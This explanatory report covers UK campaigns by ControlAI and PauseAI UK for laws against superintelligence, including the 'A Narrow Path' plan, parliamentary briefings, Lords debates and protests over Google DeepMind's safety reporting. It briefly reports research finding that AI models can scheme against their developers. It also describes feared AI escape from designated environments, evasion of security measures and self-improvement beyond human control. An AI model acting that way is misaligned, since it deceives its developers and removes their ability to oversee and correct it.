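# UK campaigns for binding AI rules: ControlAI, PauseAI UK and Parliament

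## The campaign groups and the 2024 proposal "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI and PauseAI UK are British campaign groups that want laws to stop companies from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area. Both believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one could lead to human extinction. Their campaigns concern companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Of these, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices in Britain.

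In 2023 the chief executives of the leading AI companies expressed the same fear when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers think the danger is remote, and the companies have kept building AI. Since 2024 the two groups have pressed Parliament to replace the companies' voluntary commitments with binding regulation, meaning legal rules with penalties. They have campaigned with a published plan, a statement for parliamentarians to sign, street protests and a draft bill.

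### Two small organisations

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a non-profit company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby, in the United States. It ran its first three campaigns in quick succession, one of them against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence, according to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a fundraising essay by its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. They think $50 million a year would buy roughly a 10 per cent chance of an international ban, and $500 million about 30 per cent, though they admit that these odds come mostly from gut feeling. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and press reports name Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its backers.

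ControlAI's staff brief MPs and peers privately, one at a time, on the argument that AI could cause human extinction, then ask them to sign a short campaign statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, in which each stage has a metric that a new graduate can take charge of and improve. They count a speech by a politician they have briefed only if it refers to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence, and they regard staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. They think ignorance is the main obstacle, since most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone make the case in plain words. ControlAI has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians since November 2024, as well as the Prime Minister's office. The total across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany had passed 400 by August 2026, according to ControlAI's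 *Superintelligent AI*.

PauseAI UK is a volunteer movement and the British chapter of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in 2023. Joseph Miller leads the chapter. He ran it largely alone until 2025, when he began to give it most of his time, and Matilda da Rui later joined as his deputy. Staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global, the international body, paid for all of it until mid-2026, when the chapter had to start raising its own money. In spring 2026, about 20 volunteers were giving more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked. Miller would like 10,000, with a group in each constituency ready to visit their MP's office together.

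He expects advances in AI to persuade people more than anything else will. He reasons that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry, so each advance will worry more of them, and the group's job is to have a protest, a local branch or a letter ready for them. PauseAI UK therefore welcomes people who come because of jobs or killer robots and hopes they will become concerned about the risk of extinction, while ControlAI treats those subjects as a distraction.

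### The opening in Parliament

Labour promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful AI models by law, but no such bill followed its victory in that year's general election. ControlAI's brief on British policy, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, lists other commitments that the group could cite when pressing ministers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make such commitments mandatory. The government also promised to turn the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models, from an advisory body into a statutory one. AISI still tests by agreement with the companies, and a developer that withholds a model breaks no law. These commitments help campaigners because an MP risks less by asking the government to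 keep its word than by backing a new idea.

Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no ministerial post, can act on such a request in a few ways. They can table an amendment to a bill before Parliament, provided the bill deals with a related subject. In 2026 ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled one that PauseAI UK had proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Backbenchers can also secure a debate, often in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. The debate changes no law, but a minister has to reply. Finally, they can introduce a private member's bill, for instance under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in the Commons to introduce a bill. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and few private members' bills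 become law without its support.

### What the plan would forbid

ControlAI's demands go back to October 2024, when Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge published *A Narrow Path*. They asked what countries could do together, if AI does pose an extinction risk, to hold it off for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. They spent less effort on showing that AI poses this risk. One early reader checked four factual claims in the introduction and found two of them properly supported. The claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars had no source.

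The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", calls on countries to set up national laws and institutions at once to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti explained that number in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that a definite figure forces the drafters to check whether each measure would last that long, that governments are slow, and that the science of controlling AI has barely begun. He and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervened.

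Phase 0 would ban superintelligence and three developments that could lead to it. ControlAI explained its reasons most fully in a submission to the US government, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). The first ban would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, because that process could escape human control. The second would stop them from breaking out of their designated environment into other systems or networks, so that no model becomes a cyber threat or learns to evade the security measures around it. The third is meant to keep AI predictable, and would ban developing or deploying "unbounded" systems, for which the developer cannot make a robust safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument about what the system can and cannot do.

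A licensing regime would sit on top of the prohibitions. In its later British brief ControlAI put figures on three licences:

- A training licence, for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Applicants would have to show how they would manage the risks and shut the system down.
- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that run above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers, so that nobody could use large-scale computing for unregulated AI development.
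- An application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model. It would stop them from adding dangerous abilities after the original model had passed. Approval would be automatic where an application adds no significant capability.

The compute threshold is low. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, which were widely used in the industry in 2024, reach it at full speed, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to carry out 10^25 operations. The licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model by themselves, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid notice by splitting the work across small sites.

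Under the 2024 plan, national regulators independent of day-to-day politics would enforce its rules. They could halt training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Phase 1, "Stability", is international because national bans would collapse if each country feared that another was cheating. "A Narrow Path" proposes a treaty, a system of international oversight and a joint research project called GUARD, in which member states would work together instead of racing. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", with rogue development under control, scientists would develop a theory of intelligence and ways to measure it, and engineers would use them to build "transformative" AI that remains a tool. Miotti compares measuring intelligence to measuring temperature, which people could feel long before they could measure it.

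### Why the ban starts early

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a simpler law, forbidding only superintelligence, would not work because developers cannot say in advance what a model will be able to do. Using scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and performance, a company can predict that a bigger model will be more capable, but not at what size it will match a human programmer or start to persuade people. A law aimed only at the finished system might take effect after someone had built it.

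Limits on computing power also leave a gap. Miotti said that compute is a stand-in for intelligence and that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Some changed how they scaled up their models, while OpenAI's o1 used extra computation on each answer after training. ControlAI therefore wants its prohibitions to apply even to models below the licensing thresholds.

To justify the rule against AIs improving AIs, ControlAI also cites frontier companies' public statements that they intend to hand much of their research to AI systems once those systems are good enough. It argues that no company or country would control what happened after that. If that is right, a government's last chance to act usefully comes well before superintelligence exists.

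The argument is persuasive on timing but weaker on where to draw the line. Miotti himself says that science has no way to measure intelligence. Without one, a regulator can hardly tell when a model is about to surpass people at general tasks, and the main prohibition depends on that judgment. Rules about conduct are easier to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether a company is using AI to design its next model or whether a model has access to outside networks. In practice, regulators would therefore rely mostly on the rules about earlier steps, which would also burden the industry most.

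### The price, and the rivals

One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that its ban on AIs improving other AIs would prevent few dangers that the other rules didn't already cover, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reactive policy. The authors replied that they had limited the ban to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than software written by people. They said the ban would affect a very small share of AI activity.

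The rejoinder, which seems right, was that gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is mathematical optimisation, so the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The definition does exempt ordinary software, but that gives little relief to the companies the plan is about. The hard case is a common one, in which a chatbot helps an engineer write the code for training its successor.

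Enforcement is the other worry. A second reader doubted that supervising large data centres could hold back better algorithms, which do not need a large building. Enforcement in rival states would be harder still. Chinese regulators answer to the Party, and the independent national regulator that "A Narrow Path" describes has no obvious counterpart there. A country also has good reason to stay inside a treaty while it imports its advanced chips, but loses much less by leaving once it makes its own.

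When the interviewer from the Future of Life Institute suggested that such controls might look authoritarian, Miotti compared them to the controls on nuclear weapons. He said people are glad that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in the back garden, and that the system for controlling these weapons has held up despite its many flaws. The comparison works for chips and data centres, because inspectors can count them, but it works badly for algorithms. Miotti himself argues against relying on compute limits because algorithms matter a great deal.

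Miotti and colleagues have since written that a ban would, at a minimum, significantly slow the improvement of general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. They add that persuading reluctant countries to join would take an expensive mix of rewards and pressure. If China still stayed out, the countries behind the ban would have to be strong enough to deter it.

ControlAI says in its submission that the "narrow" or "tool" AI that would remain could still serve cancer research, economic growth and national security. Miotti went further on the podcast and predicted that most labour would be automated even without superintelligence. His prediction fits poorly with the submission, which also calls AI that can match people at every economically valuable task a severe danger in its own right.

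### PauseAI's global pause

PauseAI asks for a blunter measure, a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI under an international AI safety agency that would decide when work could safely resume. The halt would have no fixed length. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. Countries that feared missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share, and democracies could use it to block a system that an authoritarian government meant to use against its own people. Governments would enforce the halt through the supply chain for AI chips, which is concentrated enough for them to police. Enforcement would weaken if a country outside the agreement learned to make advanced chips for itself, a difficulty that ControlAI's treaty also faces.

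The two proposals also have different end goals. Once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, PauseAI's agency would take control of any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. "A Narrow Path" aims only for AI that remains a tool. A global pause needs other governments from the start, but "A Narrow Path" begins with laws that one parliament could pass by itself, which gave ControlAI something to put into a British bill.

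PauseAI UK leaves the drafting of treaties to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. PauseAI UK asks for less in Britain. In 2026 it began campaigning for an AI liability bill that would hold developers liable for harm that their systems enable. It thinks this is the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass soon.

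## ControlAI's campaign to sign up MPs and peers

In late 2024, ControlAI began asking parliamentarians to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which is much milder than "A Narrow Path" and leaves out its bans. Signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. They then praise specialised AI, such as systems used in medicine, and declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they urge Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

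Signing the statement commits an MP or peer to fairly little. The sentence on extinction only reports what other people have said. The claim about security is bolder, because signatories assert it as fact. But they do not call for a ban, a licensing system or a pause, or promise to vote for anything.

ControlAI and its supporters sometimes describe the signatures as if they meant more than they do. When Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, became the 90th signatory in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, told the Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and immediately added that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. Both statements were true, but a listener could easily have concluded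 that all of them had endorsed the ban. Better evidence of support for a ban came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to back one (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### From a cold email to a speech

ControlAI's method has five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and action in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, described the early steps in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). At first she looked for people with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. She then wrote to parliamentarians she had no connection with, which worked better than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly when they did not answer, and some thanked her for it. An MP typically has three to five staff, who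 spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Many parliamentarians were glad to have 45 minutes to ask basic questions. She judged that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

Two ControlAI staff usually give the briefing. García Martínez opens by showing the listener the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting them read the names of its signatories, because they would have no reason to believe a campaigner's bare claim that AI could wipe out humanity. She then explains what worries the signatories. Developers train AI models on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and understand little of what results. She may also describe an experiment in which Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that AI models could scheme against their developers' intentions.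 She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them.

Some parliamentarians reply that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares so they could speak about them too. Another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

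The approach suits busy people, but it relies heavily on authority. The list of names naturally leaves out experts who disagree, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off. An MP or peer with no time to read about AI is unlikely to hear his case in the same meeting.

ControlAI then asks the MP or peer to sign its statement. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, but ControlAI kept the word. Its staff also ask each person they meet to suggest a colleague. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation, such as speeches, newspaper articles, questions to ministers and amendments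 like the one on shutting down data centres.

### How the list grew

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, and about three members of staff ran the campaign. It had the support of 90 lawmakers by 11 November 2025 and passed 100 a month later, as Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

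The list is unusually cross-party. It includes John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, as well as Greens, Scottish and Welsh nationalists and two bishops. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, also signed.

ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month up to November 2025 and about six a month from then until May 2026. In August its website still gave the total as "over 125". These figures do not show the growth that García Martínez describes. She says that support began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 names, as signatories introduced their colleagues, and that by early 2026 the message was spreading faster and faster. One likely reason for the difference is that ControlAI's aim had changed. By February 2026 García Martínez was using more of her conversations to argue for a prohibition,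 and a signatory who comes to support one does not add to the count.

ControlAI reports that 48.5 per cent of the politicians it met who were not already supporters later signed, up from about one in three in May 2025. That is a high rate, although politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore it. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so at that rate briefings can account for only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The rest signed by email or before their meeting began, which fits García Martínez's account of colleagues recruiting one another.

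### Faster than other campaigns?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* assesses whether 125 signatures is a good result. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time. It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, ranks it among the fastest and most efficient, and recommends that donors give it more money. Its two writers, one of whom posts as lgonza, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They disclose this and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

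Seven of the nine campaigns recruited national or devolved politicians. The last column divides the number of supporters by the length of the campaign.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the campaign statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
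| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters to a newspaper | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |

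The other two, Greenpeace's Climate Vote and a pledge by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, recruited voters and local councillors, so their totals are weak evidence of how hard it is to win over an MP.

ControlAI's lead shrinks when the campaigns are compared on the same basis. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI signed up about 35 MPs a year, the same rate as Zero Hour and well under half that of the People's Pledge. The overall rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 a year to about 75.

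The claim about efficiency is also shaky. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each member of staff who worked on Parliament. Zero Hour had one or two such staff, so its figure is between 22 and 45, and either campaign could have been more efficient.

The comparison lists ControlAI's share of "all parliamentarians" as about 8.9 per cent, against the 6.8 per cent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge, but the 8.9 per cent looks like a mistake. If 125 people are 8.9 per cent, the total is about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords alone. But 32 of the 125 sit in the devolved legislatures. The 93 at Westminster are about 6.6 per cent of its members. If the total includes the 279 or so devolved seats, all 125 are about 7.4 per cent. Either way, ControlAI's share is close to that of the Palestine campaign.

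The campaigns also asked for different things. An MP risks almost nothing by signing a Commons motion, which is what the Big Ask requested. Zero Hour wanted MPs to back a particular bill, which is a firmer commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. But the climate campaigns raised a subject that every MP already knew. Before ControlAI started, lgonza could find only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Recruiting 93 MPs and peers on such an unfamiliar subject is impressive for three people without contacts, even if their campaign was not the fastest.

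An MP's or peer's signature does not guarantee a vote for legislation. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the Big Ask climate campaign began, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. At a similar stage in its own campaign, in May 2026, ControlAI had two Lords debates and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered.

ControlAI's staff mostly meet backbenchers, while the AI industry mostly meets ministers. lgonza used official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 to count at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the technology department, industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings. These numbers show who has access, but not what anyone said. Ministers also meet AI companies about investment and public services,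 and the companies do not all want the same rules.

### Press, polls and paid videos

The Guardian covered the campaign's hundredth supporter in December 2025. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* did too, and included the technology department's reply that Britain already regulates AI and that its framework can keep up. In July 2026, Ahmed's Fortune column *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed the campaign. The column was sympathetic and quoted nobody who doubted the danger.

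Signatories also differ in what they want. City AM reports that Camrose has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which developers would have to test and fit with off switches. Baroness Berger, a Labour politician whom Ahmed describes as leading the charge, said success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. A supporter of the bans ControlAI proposes might worry that more British investment would add another competitor to the race.

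ControlAI also commissioned polling from YouGov, which TIME reported in 2025. In her briefings, García Martínez cites its findings that 79 per cent of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She does not give the question wording or the sample size. The figures suggest that binding regulation would be popular, but neither concerns extinction or a ban. They also do not measure whether anyone would change their vote over the issue.

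To reach the public, ControlAI pays popular YouTube creators. Its own channel had just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. One of the videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Such titles attract viewers, but they make it easier for opponents to accuse the group of scaremongering. They also seem at odds with García Martínez's advice that campaigners should earn trust by speaking carefully and being open about their doubts.

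Mass campaigning has directly produced few signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza credits the emails with five to ten new signatories. García Martínez thinks they also made MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

### Two debates in the Lords

The campaign reached the floor of the House of Lords in January 2026, when peers held two short debates on superintelligence. Neither led to a vote.

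Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative signatory, opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international agreement to prohibit it. Other speakers clearly drew on the briefings, making two points that García Martínez had recommended the year before as easy to remember and repeat. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow AI instead of building it piece by piece. Goldsmith quoted a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was more sceptical and thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI. Lord Leong, speaking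 for the government, doubted that a single bill could cover everything.

The second debate, on 29 January, was about whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who asked the question, also thanked ControlAI (Hansard, 2026). He argued that countries had agreed treaties in times at least as tense as now, including a nuclear arms treaty in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, and that no government would gain from losing control of its own military systems. Foster thought Britain could bring countries together because it had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. She and Hunt both noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined.

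Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that the world can act quickly, and said every country had signed it within two years. But it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. The protocol is still a success, but countries joined much too slowly to support his argument, since he also said that many experts expect superintelligence within five to ten years.

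The doubters mostly accepted the danger but questioned a moratorium as the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as an independent crossbencher, spoke to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and concluded that nobody could enforce one. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, agreed that moratoriums do not work and did not want to lose medical advances.

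Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried most about who would ignore the rules. He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible facilities, and superintelligence would be easier to hide. If the first to build it takes everything, he argued, a one-sided halt would hand victory to a rogue state or a terrorist group. Hunt had asked for an international halt, so this objection did not apply to his proposal. Markham's point about hiding applies to a treaty too, though he probably overstated it. As Goldsmith had observed three weeks earlier, the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in very large data centres, which governments can monitor, at least until better algorithms reduce the need for them.

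Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium, and the other five opposed it or thought it unworkable. Four of the five supporters are on ControlAI's list of signatories, and none of the other six speakers are. The briefings may have persuaded those four, or ControlAI may have signed up peers who already agreed with it.

Binding rules had broader support than a moratorium. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on whether the law should require companies to let AISI test their models. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report how they use AI and submit to audits, and Patel wanted Britain to regulate alongside countries such as South Korea. All three held positions close to the campaign statement, although none had signed it.

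Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not mention a moratorium. She said that existing regulators should supervise most AI at the point of use, that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that a £15 million project was funding research on keeping AI under human control. She would not speculate about legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it were competitive in AI, and pointed to more than £500 million for British start-ups. Clement-Jones had objected earlier in the debate that rules on use come too late for a system already beyond human control, and Lloyd did not answer him directly.

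## PauseAI UK's protests and its letter to Google DeepMind

While ControlAI briefs politicians in private, PauseAI UK tries to get people to protest in public. Campaigner Alistair Stewart organised its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross. Joseph Miller, who now runs the group, told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that he was the only other person there. The pair set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*.

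In June 2023, PauseAI called volunteers to the government's Office for AI to urge Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to pause AI development (PauseAI, 2023). In October, Parliament Square was one of seven sites in a protest across six countries. None of the British protests drew as many as 50 people until 2025. On 9 February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris, Valentine Jones counted around 20 protesters in Parliament Square. They wanted the leaders at the summit to agree a treaty pausing advanced AI. Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, did not go to Paris.

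### The case against Google DeepMind

The group got further with a narrower complaint, that Google had broken a promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a model card, which describes how a system was built and tested. A six-page card appeared three weeks later, with some of Google's own test results but nothing about outside evaluations. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a specialist in AI governance who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google later mentioned "external testers" without naming them, and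 would not tell Fortune whether any government was among them.

On 30 June 2025 protesters held a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists three demands: that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models, and state for each release who tested it and when. PauseAI still wanted an eventual moratorium, but for now it asked Google only to keep its existing promises.

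PauseAI UK's members then emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter with the same three demands. The group published it on 29 August with 60 parliamentarians' signatures, a total that later reached 63. The signatories included Lord Browne, who also signed ControlAI's statement. They called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its Seoul commitments. It said that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

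Whether Google broke its reporting commitment depends largely on what "deployment" means. The company had called the March release a preview and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. It published a longer report in late June. But if a preview that anyone can use is not a deployment, a developer can put off its safety report for as long as it calls the model a preview. The campaigners' definition, which counts a public preview as deployment, is better because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it.

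The complaint about AISI is weaker. By PauseAI's own account, the companies had agreed to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" and to be open about who was involved, which is not a promise to give AISI every model before release. Google's clearest failure was its refusal to say who had tested the model. Other companies were also publishing less. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail, Nolan reports, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

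Google had refused for months to say whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In response to the letter and TIME's questions, it named AISI and three private testers. A bigger change came a couple of months later, when Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. Miller notes this in *One year of PauseAI UK*, his 2026 review of the group's work, but doesn't claim that the letter caused it. The timing is the only evidence that it did. The signatories had asked Google to disclose who tested its models, not to give AISI early access. Google already worked with AISI, and specialists had been criticising the company since the spring. Pressure from sixty parliamentarians probably made it more awkward for Google to leave AISI out a second time, but the company may have intended to include it anyway.

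### Debates, amendments and liability

Several of the MPs who signed the letter spoke in a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety in December 2025. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and helped to organise it, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes three MPs used the group's notes: Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and two who were elected as independents, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. None of the three belongs to the governing party, so they could put the arguments on the record but had little influence over ministers.

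The debate helped the group most by strengthening its relationship with Mohamed, who tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asked for its advice when he had a chance to question ministers. Lake kept in touch but did not table an amendment. One of the group's proposals for the bill was a modest, practical channel for telling AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Other efforts reached few people. Two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers came to a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB-1047, a proposed Californian AI law.

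The liability law that PauseAI UK wants would cover very serious harm, such as an attack on national infrastructure or the making of a biological weapon. On the sign-up page for a lobbying day on 23 June 2026, PauseAI UK gave the example of one person who had used commercial AI that February to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the data of 195 million people. It argued that companies that profit from creating such risks should pay when the harm occurs, which would give them a reason to prevent it.

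Liability suits that kind of case well because there are victims to compensate and a company to sue, although a court would still have to decide how much the model contributed. It is poorly suited to the group's main fear, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company that thinks the chance is tiny will not change its plans much to avoid a fine it never expects to pay. The law's appeal is that MPs can support it without believing in superintelligence.

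On the lobbying day, volunteers could meet their MP by appointment or fill in a green card, the form constituents use to ask an MP to come out of the chamber and talk. Twelve people had signed up on the event page, fewer than the 20 volunteers Miller would like in each constituency.

### Marching with Pull the Plug

PauseAI UK's partner for its next big protest was Pull the Plug, a group founded in late 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group's complaints are about AI that already exists. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists the use of copyrighted work to train models, misinformation,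 invasions of privacy and damage to the environment, and argues that women, racialised people and trans people often suffer most.

On 28 February 2026 the two groups and several smaller ones marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", far more than anyone else reported.

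Miller says his group and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers, so the alliance roughly doubled the size of the march. It also brought together campaigners who worry about extinction and campaigners who worry about harm today, two camps that have often been hostile to each other. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that nobody had to choose between them.

The marchers Transformer's reporter met had come for many different reasons. Several thought most uses of AI were frivolous, and many brought up data centres and water. One of three friends who write and illustrate picture books had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of banning all uses. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was closer to PauseAI's usual supporters. "I'm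 not a luddite," he said, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

These groups can march together more easily than they can agree on a law. AI companies could meet some of Pull the Plug's main complaints by paying artists and building cleaner data centres, and still carry on towards superintelligence. A global pause on more powerful models would leave in place today's chatbots and the harms Pull the Plug objects to. The groups also disagree about who should decide. A citizens' assembly might hear the evidence and vote to let AI development continue, which PauseAI could not accept while it believes that this might kill everyone. PauseAI's invitation to the march, *March Against the Machines*, used the title Pull the Plug preferred, but Miller's review calls the event the "March for AI Safety".

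### Jacob Coxon's resignation

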